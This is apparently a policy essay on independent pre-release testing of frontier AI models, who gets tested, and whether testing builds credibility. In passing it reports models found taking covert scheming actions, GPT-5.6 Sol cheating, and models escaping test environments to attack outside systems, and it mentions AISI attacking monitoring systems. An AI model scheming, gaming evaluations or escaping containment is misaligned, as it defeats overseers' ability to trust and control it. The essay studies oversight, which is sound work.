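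OpenAI's chief executive has since promised employee-like access for independent evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support, according to Charnock and colleagues, but neither company has publicly hosted an assessment.

### Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio

Other independent evaluators tend to specialise. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model appears to follow its developer's wishes while secretly pursuing something else. In a joint project described in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), Apollo and OpenAI tested for covert actions, such as deliberately withholding information relevant to a task, and found them in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

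All four models were already public, and anyone can test a competitor's public model as a paying customer. Including Gemini and Claude in the study therefore does not prove that Google or Anthropic worked with Apollo on it. OpenAI was much more involved. The project trained special versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting, then tested whether the training had worked. Apollo could not have done that with only public access to the models. Apollo has also tested OpenAI models before release, including GPT-5.6.

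Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, published with the models in April 2025, lists the firm as an outside tester alongside METR and Apollo. Anthropic also used the firm's work for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

SecureBio has tested an unreleased OpenAI model and also works with Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2026 SecureBio evaluation as an example of testing a version of a model with its safeguards off. Only the developer of a closed model can supply such a version, so these tests depend on the developer's cooperation even when the evaluator designs all the questions.

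Anthropic named two outside evaluators, METR and Frontier Design, when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5*. It has also been in contact with Accenture, Faculty, Hugging Face and SecureBio, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. This contact does not mean that the firms have completed any tests, and little information is public yet about what they will examine.

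Anthropic plans to divide its evaluators into three levels. SecureBio, which needs permission to publish, is at the lowest. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest level. A statement that an outside organization has "tested" an Anthropic model could therefore refer to very different arrangements.

### Google's unnamed testers

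Google DeepMind often does not name its outside testers. Its technical report on Gemini 1.5 Pro described testing by unnamed groups from universities, civil society and business. The groups had several weeks with a February 2024 version of the model and could turn its safety filters down or off. They designed their own methods, and Google paid them for their time. In November 2025, however, Google named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode as outside assessors of Gemini 3.

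Counting only named evaluators understates how much outside testing Google gets, because some of its testers are anonymous. But readers cannot check an anonymous tester's expertise or ask whether it agrees with the developer's summary of its findings.

The same problem affects the rest of the record to some degree. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. When developers share more, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, the scope and what is published. A smaller developer that paid for a test and kept the results private would not appear in any of these records.

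### What has changed since 2024?

Independent testing before release was rare until recently, even at the largest companies. In May 2024 the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that METR had tested GPT-4 and an Anthropic model in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since, contrary to a common belief that it had continuing early access to new models. He initially knew of only one recent case of a developer sharing a model with an outside evaluator before release, Google DeepMind's sharing with AISI, which he considered minimal. He later added a case he had missed, Google's outside testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

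Stein-Perlman wanted developers to give their models to expert teams with standardised tests, which he estimated could take 10,000 hours to develop. He was asking for more than red-teaming, in which a handful of specialists might each spend ten hours trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. SecureBio was among the organisations that wanted to do this work. One of its staff replied that, without a government mandate, it would be up to individual companies to arrange it.

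His description of METR is out of date. Eleven of the 12 partnership reports in METR's table were published after he wrote it, and METR now has people working inside Anthropic. SecureBio has also received unreleased models. But nearly all of METR's new published work has been with OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had already tried it in 2023.

### Differences among the large developers

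METR's record gives the clearest comparison between companies. In the table below, the two reports that cover both OpenAI and Anthropic count once for each company.

| Developer | Model reports in partnership with METR | Other public cooperation with METR |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9 | Frontier Risk Report; review of gpt-oss methods; two embedded assessments |
| Anthropic | 5 | Frontier Risk Report; five reviews of risk reports; embedded assessment of monitoring; study of AI research; employee-level access |
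| Google | 0 | Frontier Risk Report |
| Meta | 0 | Frontier Risk Report |
| Amazon | 0 | Earlier risk assessment pilot |
| xAI | 0 | Access and free tokens |
| Microsoft | 0 | None known |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI | 0 | None known, though METR has tested models from all three |
| Mistral, Cohere | 0 | None known |

Large developers differ from one another in their dealings with independent evaluators at least as much as some of them differ from smaller developers. METR has published no partnership with Microsoft or Mistral, although Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI and far more money than Mistral. Meta has no known agreement with CAISI, but it let METR examine its most capable internal model. A CAISI agreement therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether a company works with independent evaluators.

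At least four large companies have given METR access to models that the public could not use, but no smaller developer is publicly known to have done so. METR's known tests of smaller companies' models were all of open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. A smaller company that keeps its model's weights private and has no arrangement with an evaluator can expect at most a test through its public interface.

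## Why is testing concentrated on the largest developers?

Testing focuses on the largest developers mainly because they build most of the models that testers worry about, and because nobody can test an unreleased model unless its developer agrees. The shortage of testers, the effort of setting up each relationship and testers' dependence on developers' goodwill probably also contribute, but it is hard to say how much.

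### Testers look for the most capable models

The AI Safety Institute (2024), as AISI was then called, said it did not have the capacity to evaluate every released model. It chose models based on how accessible they would be and how likely they were to have harmful capabilities, which it estimated partly from the computing power used to train them.

An institute needs a proxy for danger, such as computing power, because it can't know how dangerous a model is until it has tested it. But computing power is expensive, so a rule that selects for it will mostly select rich companies, even if the institute doesn't consider wealth. AISI acknowledged that its criteria were proxies and hoped to develop more rigorous estimates. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests, and its criteria may have changed since 2024.

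A good argument for starting with the most capable models is that they are the most likely to do something no earlier model could, such as finding a new way into a secure network. A weaker model released later adds little to what an attacker can already get.

If capability attracts testers, they should test capable models regardless of who built them, and to some extent they do. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI also assessed both models, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. DeepSeek and Z.ai are far smaller than Google or Microsoft, so the institutes' interest isn't limited to the largest developers.

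But the developers had already released these models, so capability seems to explain which models get tested better than it explains when. The risks make a strong case for testing open-weight models early, because they are the most accessible kind and a developer can't take one back once people have copies. However, closed models with similar abilities had been available for months, which gave defenders some time to prepare.

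### There are few testers

The two main government institutes differ greatly in size:

| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Regular yearly funding | $10 million | £66 million (about $89 million) |
| Additional money | $10 million loan, split across two years | £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations staff |
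| Leadership | Acting director | Interim director |

CAISI has received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it also counts half of a loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund.

Comparisons with Britain differ mainly because some include the loan and others don't. In October, Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, AISI's £66 million is about $89 million. That is almost six times CAISI's $15 million with the loan, which matches Transformer's ratio, and almost nine times its $10 million without the loan. ABC News reported that CAISI's $10 million was about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which implies a British budget of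 about $80 million, so the calculation may have used a different exchange rate.

AISI's annual budget is about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column. The column also says AISI received £240 million from the government in 2025, which presumably covers several years. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports £120 million of new money, which Professional Security's *Budget comments* confirms was in the Budget. It is unclear how many years the £120 million covers, so it shouldn't be added to the £66 million.

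IFP, a think tank, argues that even $15 million is too little for the tasks the administration has given CAISI. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind the bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis, thinks it will eventually need about $100 million a year. His bill provides $20 million, the most that a House spending ceiling currently allows. More money would not solve CAISI's problems immediately. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top science and technology official, told a House hearing in July that the experts it needs could easily earn more in the private sector.

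CAISI has also lost two directors since April and still lacks a permanent one, which probably makes hiring harder.

Other countries' institutes add less capacity than one would expect from their number. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined three joint exercises by an international network of ten institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute designed tasks on fraud and phishing for one exercise and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model.

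Independent evaluators are small too. METR lists about 25 technical staff, not counting its leadership. The six researchers it placed at Anthropic in October would be roughly a quarter of that number. Hiring may limit METR more than money does. It reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*, but it has struggled to hire.

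This shortage forces testers to choose, but it doesn't explain why they choose the same companies. If staff were the main constraint, a growing institute should take on new developers. UK AISI had two dozen researchers in early 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff. In November 2024 it named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies whose most advanced models it had tested, and its publicly documented pre-release tests still cover only those three. Some of the added staff time has gone into other work, such as attacking the systems that leading companies use to monitor their own models. Testing these three companies' frequent new models may have taken up much of the rest.

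CAISI's experience also suggests this. It went from two testing agreements to five while its regular budget stayed flat and its leadership was in turmoil. But an agreement does not guarantee testing, and CAISI may be spreading its staff more thinly.

### Each relationship has a fixed cost

Before a developer hands over an unreleased model, it needs to know that the tester won't leak it. In a post on its precautions, last updated in February 2026, METR described how much work this takes. New employees get individual training in which a colleague asks them sensitive questions to see how they respond. Staff learn not to put sensitive information in calendar event names, which may appear on screens outside meeting rooms. They also learn that confirming METR does not have access to a model can reveal sensitive information.

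For each evaluation, METR makes a secret copy of its testing code that only the people working on that evaluation can open. Staff can reach most services only from approved devices, and METR undergoes security tests and audits at least once a year. Contracts also take work, and a law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), advised METR on negotiating the agreements for its Frontier Risk Report.

Only some of these costs favour large developers:

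- METR pays for security systems and staff training once, and can then use them for any developer.
- Each new developer requires a contract, a way to access its models and time to learn how its tools work.
- Each new model requires a codename, a copy of the code and the test itself.

A company that releases models often can spread the work of contracting and setup over many tests. If this initial work takes *F* days and testing each model takes *V* days, then testing *n* models takes *F*/*n* + *V* days per model. Suppose, for illustration, that the initial work takes 30 working days and each test takes 20. Testing would then take 50 days for a developer with one model, but about 23 days per model for a developer with nine, the number of OpenAI reports on METR's list.

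The developer has fixed costs too, because it has to negotiate the contract, prepare a version of the model with its safeguards turned off, and answer the tester's questions. A large company can give these jobs to specialists, while a small one may have to take engineers off the model they are trying to finish.

After models escaped their test environments and attacked outside systems in 2026, companies tightened or paused some external testing. Stricter security requirements are likely to further raise the cost of each testing relationship, which would make testers and developers more reluctant to start new ones.

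If fixed costs mattered most, testers would keep returning to developers they already knew. METR's long series of reports on OpenAI and Anthropic fits this explanation, but Google's case fits it poorly. Google releases models often and already had an agreement with METR for the Frontier Risk Report, yet no reports on its individual models have followed. METR's post gives no figures for money or staff time, so the size of the effect is unknown.

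### Evaluators depend on developers' goodwill

METR does not accept payment for assessing risks, including testing models and reviewing companies' risk reports. It receives donations and has a small contract to advise the European AI Office. AISI is among its funders, so the British government pays for some of METR's work as well as running its own tests.

Neither a small developer nor OpenAI can therefore buy METR's time as it would buy an accountant's. The rule stops rich companies from outbidding poor ones, but METR then has to choose its work in some other way. Its stated purpose is to study the most advanced AI agents, so it has little reason to test a model that is a year behind the leaders.

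Large developers can also offer METR free tokens, which help its own research, so a good relationship with a leading company is useful to METR even when there is no model to test. A smaller developer's tokens would be less useful to researchers who want to study the strongest systems available.

In an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said its future as an outside evaluator would depend in part on whether companies wanted to work with it and would give it the necessary access. It would also depend on whether METR could hire enough people without neglecting its main priority, developing the science of evaluation. Testing another company's model therefore competes with METR's own research for staff time.

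Adan and colleagues assess this dependence by asking who controls the money, computing power and model access that an evaluation needs. In their study of African evaluation projects, they treated a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control, but free credits from a company as only partly so, because the company can withdraw them. By that standard, METR controls the money for its salaries but not its access to unreleased models.

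However, a developer's goodwill doesn't guarantee a published test, as xAI's free tokens show. Testers can also test a public model without it. Goodwill matters most when they want to see a model before release, examine its internals or use a version without safeguards.

### Some developers don't ask, refuse or fall outside the remit

A developer may have no outside tester because it never looked for one, and the American and British institutes can't compel anyone to take part. A company that sells document search to banks may see little point in having specialists check whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

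A company can publish a safety policy without having outside testers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published policies for managing severe risks from their models. Only five of them have CAISI agreements. The other seven include Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, which have plenty of money and lawyers. The remaining four are Cohere, the coding start-up Magic, the South Korean internet company Naver and G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates. These four have at least told the public that they take severe risks seriously, so they are plausible candidates for external testing.

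Large companies can also decline to take part in testing. The US government was pressing Meta to join in June 2026, so Meta's absence at that point was not due to a lack of testers or government interest.

An institute's national remit can also leave companies out. CAISI's tasks include representing American interests abroad and guarding against foreign regulation of American technology, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it. Transformer describes managing agreements with leading developers and evaluating foreign models as separate parts of CAISI's job. All five of CAISI's partners are American companies or, like the London-based Google DeepMind, belong to one. A Canadian or French developer doesn't clearly fit under either the agreements or the foreign evaluations.

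AISI's best-documented partners are American-owned, so developers clearly don't have to be British to work with it. CAISI's remit may help to explain why Cohere and Mistral have no agreement with CAISI, but it can't explain why AISI has no known record of testing their models before release.

### How well do the explanations fit the awkward cases?

xAI and Microsoft both backed government testing in November 2023 but signed with CAISI only in May 2026. Capability may have made them desirable partners, but it doesn't explain when they joined. The two companies are unlikely to have first built a model worth testing in the same week, and Google DeepMind, which signed with them, had been building leading models for years. Microsoft's delay is partly explained by the fact that it relied mainly on OpenAI's models for a long time. CAISI's regular budget hadn't grown, so that doesn't explain the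 timing either. The shared date suggests that the government changed its approach, or that all three companies became more willing at about the same time.

Amazon's case shows that wealth alone doesn't secure testing. The company can easily afford the fixed costs, and its earlier pilot with METR suggests that it isn't opposed to outside scrutiny in principle, yet it has no known agreement with either institute. Testers may consider its models less capable than the leaders', or Amazon may not have asked for testing. The public record is consistent with both explanations.

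Cohere has a memorandum with the British government, so it was able to get officials' attention and negotiate with them. The difficulty of making contact therefore can't fully explain why no test is known to have followed. The AI Security Institute (AISI) may not think Cohere's models are risky enough, and Cohere may care more about selling to public services. AISI does work with smaller companies when they raise a problem it wants to study. In February 2026 it announced a partnership with ElevenLabs, which specialises in voice AI, on the security and social effects of that technology. The announcement concerned research rather than testing a model before release, but it shows that AISI has no general rule against small partners.

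**Chinese developers.** DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are the best evidence that capability attracts testers and that developers' consent matters. CAISI, AISI or METR has examined models from each of them, but there is no public sign that any of the four gave these testers a model before release. Politics makes cooperation with CAISI especially unlikely. In July 2026 the Trump administration was looking for ways to restrict Chinese open models, according to Axios reporting relayed by NDTV. A Chinese company that cooperated would be giving early access to a government that might want to keep its product off the market.

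These cases best support two explanations. Testers seek out capable models, including some from smaller companies, and developers' willingness to be tested largely determines whether testing happens before release. The well-documented shortage of testers helps explain why some developers must go without testing, but it is less helpful in explaining which ones do.

The effects of fixed costs and goodwill are much harder to separate, because both would lead METR to keep working with OpenAI and Anthropic. An interest in the most capable models would have the same effect. The three causes also reinforce one another. A company with a leading model attracts a tester, the two sides negotiate a contract and learn to trust each other, and the next test becomes easier to arrange.

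The public record also doesn't show whether testers passed over Amazon, Cohere and Mistral or the companies never asked to be tested. If a smaller developer asked for a test and was refused, that would be good evidence that the shortage of testers, or their preferences, keeps such companies out. METR's confidentiality rules would make a refusal hard to spot, so the company would probably have to disclose it.

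## Does external testing make a developer more credible?

In theory, external testing should make a developer more credible if the tester can publish bad results as well as good ones. How much it does so in practice is unknown, because no published study appears to have measured whether external testing raises an AI developer's sales or its customers' trust. Most of the public evidence is about what developers and policy researchers think testing is worth.

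### Why buyers might distrust an untested developer

Sellers usually know more about a product than buyers do. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether a seller with a poor product could exploit this by saying nothing. He concluded that the seller couldn't if buyers can check any claim for free and sellers can't get away with lying.

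His example is a monopolist that sells apples in closed boxes. A box holds up to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller knows how many are inside. If the seller promises at least six apples on the label, buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so it might as well state the true number.

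Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, similarly concluded that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to the product. Economists call the process "unravelling". Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, describe how the best firm discloses its quality to stand out, which gives the second-best firm a reason to do the same, and so on until only the worst firm stays silent.

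If AI developers were like apple sellers, every developer with a safe model would have it tested and publish the results, and buyers would be right to suspect the rest. But Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind unravelling, and AI testing violates at least three of them:

- Disclosure must cost nothing. External testing requires contracts, staff and time, and when disclosure is costly, only sellers above a certain quality find it worthwhile.
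- Sellers must know their own quality. A developer may not know what its model can do until somebody with the right skills has tested it.
- Quality must run along a single scale. A high score on a cyberattack test might attract a security company and alarm a hospital.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied why company managers sometimes withhold information that would move their share price. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, summarise the problem he identified: if some sellers have no evidence about their quality, a seller with bad evidence can stay silent and pass for one of them. An AI developer without a test report may have failed a test, turned one down or never found a tester, and a buyer often can't tell which.

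### A worked illustration

Suppose there are 100 developers, and 80 of them would pass a certain test. A share *a* of the developers can get the test, and whether they can get it doesn't depend on whether they would pass. Those that pass publish the report, while those that fail or can't get the test publish nothing.

If *a* is 0.9, then 72 of the 80 good developers publish a report. That leaves 28 silent developers: eight good ones that couldn't get a test and 20 that would fail or have failed. A buyer who comes across a silent developer should therefore think it has an 8 in 28 chance of being good, or about 29%. The general formula is:

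P(would pass | no report) = 0.8(1 − *a*) / (0.8(1 − *a*) + 0.2)

| Share of developers that can get a test | Chance that a silent developer would pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 29% |
| 100% | 0% |

If every developer can get its model tested, a buyer can conclude that a developer that publishes no result failed, as in Grossman's apple example. But when hardly any developers can get a test, a buyer learns almost nothing from a missing result, because the developer may never have had access to one.

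A buyer's judgment of a silent developer therefore depends heavily on how many developers the buyer thinks can get a test. Suppose only 10% can, but a buyer who has read about the testing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models assumes that 90% can. The buyer will give a silent developer a 29% chance of being good when the right figure is 78%. A smaller developer loses most when buyers wrongly assume that it could have had a test.

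The developers would still be unequal if the buyer corrected this mistake. In this example, a published pass raises a developer to 100%, while an untested developer stays at 78% however good its model is. A developer that took the test and failed also gets 78%, because the buyer can't distinguish it from developers that had no access.

The same reasoning suggests that buyers should consider which developer is involved when a test report is missing. METR's list of model evaluations has no report on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could clearly have asked for one, so buyers should give its absence more weight than the absence of a report on a Cohere model. There are innocent explanations, since METR now spends more of its time assessing whole companies, and UK AISI has published findings on Astra. But a developer that regularly publishes test reports creates an expectation that it will continue, which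 Dranove and Jin cite as one reason a seller with good results today might hesitate to start disclosing them.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

The illustration assumes that the test is never wrong, that buyers know 80% of developers would pass, and that every developer able to get a test takes it. The last assumption doesn't always hold, as Meta's delay in signing with CAISI shows. Access is also related to quality, because testers look for the most capable models, which may be more dangerous than average.

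Buyers may not reason this carefully either. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which one player could choose whether to reveal private information to another. Players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, much as the theory predicts. But many of the players receiving the information weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Buyers like these would rate an untested developer closer to the 80% average than the formula implies, so the developer would lose less by staying silent. A bank's purchasing department might be harder to fool than players in a simple game, though.

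In the illustration, untested developers are penalized entirely because tested companies can hide their failures. If testers published every result, only developers without access would have no published result, and 80% of them would pass if tested, whatever the value of *a*. Buyers would then have no reason to rate an untested developer below average. Smaller developers therefore have a stake in who controls publication, even if no tester has ever examined their models.

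### What testers choose to reveal

Testers may also hold information back. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies certifiers that gather information about sellers and decide how much to share with buyers. In the markets it considers, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade. Competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

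Dranove and Jin are less optimistic about competition, because it lets sellers shop around. Suppose a model that ought to fail has a one-in-five chance of passing any test by luck. A developer that orders three independent tests then has a 49% chance of getting at least one pass to publish. The published results will be too favourable even if all three testers are honest.

Asseyer and Weksler explain why a profit-maximising certifier may leave some sellers uncertified. If every seller bought certification, buyers would assume the worst about anything sold without a certificate. When some sellers go without, uncertified goods keep a reasonable price, so a seller that gets a bad result can hide it and sell anyway. Sellers will pay more for certification that gives them this option, so the certifier can charge a higher fee.

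A less precise certificate can therefore give the market more information, because more sellers get one and disclose it. Asseyer and Weksler give two examples consistent with this. Only about half of American municipal bonds have a credit rating, typically on a scale of around 20 steps. Energy Star, a simple American label for efficient appliances, has reached 96% of the dishwasher market.

These theories fit AI testing only loosely. CAISI and AISI are public bodies, and METR takes no payment for its evaluations, so none of the three has a profit to maximise. The theories are more relevant to commercial evaluators.

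Most AI tests also lack a pass mark. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) notes that certifiers with pass/fail labels, such as the product-safety company Underwriters Laboratories, typically keep the exact results confidential. Buyers still learn from the label that the product has met a standard. If they learn only that CAISI has tested a model, they don't know whether it did well, or what would count as doing well.

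### Does anyone reward developers for being tested?

OpenAI and Anthropic both credit outside testers in their system cards. The companies presumably expect this to impress people, but they may be thinking of regulators, researchers or future employees more than customers.

OpenAI has also defended CAISI. By June 2026 it and other companies had talked to administration officials about preserving the centre's power, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. OpenAI later asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News. This suggests that OpenAI sees some benefit in testing, but it may have had reasons besides credibility. Security officials were gaining influence over testing at the time, and analysts thought these officials might slow down releases. OpenAI may therefore have preferred to be tested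 by CAISI, which it already knew.

#### Published ratings

Several organisations publish ratings of AI companies' safety practices, which could in principle give companies a better public reputation for having their models tested. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written safety policies of twelve companies for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. It used 65 weighted criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company's response. The criteria on audit are in the last group.

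| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest overall score (Anthropic) | 34% |
| Median overall score | 18% |
| Lowest overall score (Cohere) | 8% |
| Score of a company that adopted the best practice found on every criterion | 54% |
| Median score on governance | 20% |

If all 65 criteria counted equally, each would be worth about 1.5% of the total, so a promise of external testing on its own couldn't move a company far up the ranking. The ratings are also based on companies' written policies, which may differ from what they do. A company could have METR test all its models and get little credit if its policy didn't mention outside testers.

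Anthropic, which has a lot of external testing, came first and Cohere, which has none on the public record, came last, but two companies are weak evidence that testing affects the score. A large safety staff may explain both, because it makes a company more likely to write a detailed policy and to have people who can work with testers.

The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, is broader. Stelling and colleagues describe it as having 33 indicators in six domains, many of them about practices outside the written policies. Companies can get credit on an index like this for tests that actually took place. But with so many indicators, any one practice probably has only a modest effect on a company's overall grade, unless the graders give it unusual weight.

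Stelling and colleagues say that public ratings may push companies to improve, and cite earlier research suggesting that companies respond most when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Testing could plausibly affect reputation in this way, but their study measured the contents of the policies and did not examine whether a better score brought a company customers or recruits.

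#### Buyers, investors and insurers

Brundage and colleagues argue that users, investors and insurers need reliable ways to check whether a company's promised safeguards exist. They expect rigorous auditing to make investors and customers more confident, especially in high-stakes industries. Their argument is not evidence of what these groups currently pay for.

Their recommendations suggest that the rewards are still weak. They call for faster adoption of auditing through "clarifying and strengthening incentives", and they ask governments to settle insurers' outstanding requests about whether policies may exclude AI risks. An insurer that can exclude AI losses altogether has little reason to offer a cheaper policy to a developer with a good test report.

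Dranove and Jin report the conventional wisdom that good reviews in the magazine *Consumer Reports* were critical to Japanese carmakers' success in America in the 1970s. They suggest that good reviews may be especially helpful to companies without a strong brand. If the same is true of AI, a smaller developer would gain more from a favourable METR report than OpenAI would, because OpenAI's customers already know the company. Independent testing could then help newcomers catch up, provided they could get it.

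However, a report can't influence people who never see it. Dranove and Jin note that most consumers are unaware of hospital report cards, even though hospital quality can matter enormously to patients. Somebody choosing a chatbot is unlikely to read an evaluation of how well it attacks simulated computer networks. Large businesses have more reason to read one, but nobody appears to have published data on how many do or whether the results change what they buy.

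### A test is not an approval

Neither METR nor CAISI declares models safe, as METR has warned. External testing may still make it look as though an outside body has approved a developer's model as safe.

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the first level and say that the top two aren't yet feasible.

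They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. A favorable report on one version is therefore weaker evidence about the next, and it shouldn't add to a company's credibility indefinitely.

Government testing doesn't guarantee the government's trust either. In 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, although Anthropic had worked with CAISI since 2024. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models only days before it went offline, according to Transformer, but its evaluations apparently had little influence on the outcome.

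### Who can stop a bad report?

Developers usually have at least some control over what the public learns. The terms differ widely, and what a reader can conclude from a missing finding also differs widely.

| Testing arrangement | Who can hold back findings | What a reader can tell |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI could block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information | METR disclosed this right and said that its conclusions hadn't changed |
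| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Each company controlled its own non-public information, but none could veto the report | Companies could leave early without readers knowing |
| METR's work inside Anthropic from October 2026 | Anthropic can redact certain categories of information agreed beforehand | METR can describe the kind of information removed and say whether it agrees |
| SecureBio's reviews for Anthropic | Anthropic must approve publication | A missing report could mean a bad result, or no test |
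| METR's tests of open-weight models without company help | METR alone | The developer could not have suppressed the findings |

The last arrangement gives the strongest protection against suppression, but the tester has less information about the company. The October terms at Anthropic are a reasonable compromise, because readers at least learn that something is missing. An outright veto is the worst for buyers, because it lets the developer publish only its good results. That possibility is why silence looks suspicious in the illustration above.

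There is a case for letting developers keep some results private. Companies that must publish whatever they find may look less hard for problems. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to disclose them all. A developer might similarly refuse to give testers a version of its model without safeguards if it expected every finding to be made public. Some findings would also help attackers. These reasons justify withholding particular details or delaying publication until the developer has fixed a problem, but they don't justify hiding the overall conclusion.

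Developers usually choose their testers too. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims still depend entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside assessors the companies selected. That fairly describes most tests that need a developer's cooperation, but "entirely" is too strong, since METR and the government institutes have tested open-weight models on their own initiative.

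The federation proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. Developers that opted in would pay fees to fund it. They could no longer look for a lenient auditor, and an auditor wouldn't depend on one company for its next job. Brundage and colleagues want standardised terms for auditors' work, partly to stop developers from looking for lenient auditors. Neither proposal would help a buyer much if the developer could still veto the final report.

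### CAISI's unpublished reports

CAISI used to publish assessments of how capable different models were and how they compared. Hindustan Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing them while the government carried out the new executive order on AI. CAISI continued to test models internally.

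The same people said some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation. Others in the administration resented this because they thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together.

The halt was supposed to last while the government implemented the order, but it continued past the White House's August deadline for the testing framework. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News, and CAISI still wasn't publishing in November. Analysts told Hindustan Times that the government was unlikely to keep sharing findings if security agencies gained more control. Some of what CAISI learns about cyberattacks or weapons should probably stay secret, but that doesn't explain why it can't publish anything.

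According to ABC News, critics also worry that officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the industry, because the centre's staff report informally to the White House. Others think closer ties to the White House could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders would have trouble detecting a change without published reports.

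The halt makes a CAISI test less useful to developers as evidence. A company can still say that CAISI tested its model, but customers can't look up the result. The same is true of the government's review of OpenAI's Astra model. The public therefore learns little more about a model that CAISI has tested than about one it hasn't. Some buyers may still be impressed that a model was tested, but among those who realize that a test doesn't imply a good result, the halt narrows the advantage that the five companies with CAISI agreements have over smaller developers.

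A developer that wants a government tester's name attached to specific results currently has a better chance of getting it from Britain's AISI than from its American counterpart, so AISI's published findings have become relatively more valuable.

### Embarrassing reports and believable testers

External testing can also damage a developer's reputation. METR reported unflattering findings about cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol and gaps in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. An untested competitor avoids this kind of publicity even if its model is worse.

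On the other hand, nobody would learn much from a tester that never criticised anyone. In the earlier illustration, 80% of developers would pass an accurate test. If the tester gave every model a good report, a buyer who saw one would still put the chance that the model deserved it at 80%. If the tester failed half of the models that ought to fail, the chance would be 89%, and it would reach 100% only if the tester failed all of them. Unfavourable findings therefore give buyers a reason to trust the same tester's good reports.

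When a tester criticises one company, that company suffers the embarrassment, while the tester's other clients share the benefit of its greater credibility. METR's criticism of Anthropic, for example, made METR a little more believable about OpenAI as well. A developer thinking only of its own reputation would like METR to be strict with everyone else. Each company therefore has a reason to ask for control over publication, even though all of them would gain from a tester that none of them controlled.

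So far, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have punished METR for unfavorable findings, and both later let its researchers work inside the company. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that customers rewarded the companies for being open. Outsiders also can't tell whether any disputes ended with a finding being left out.

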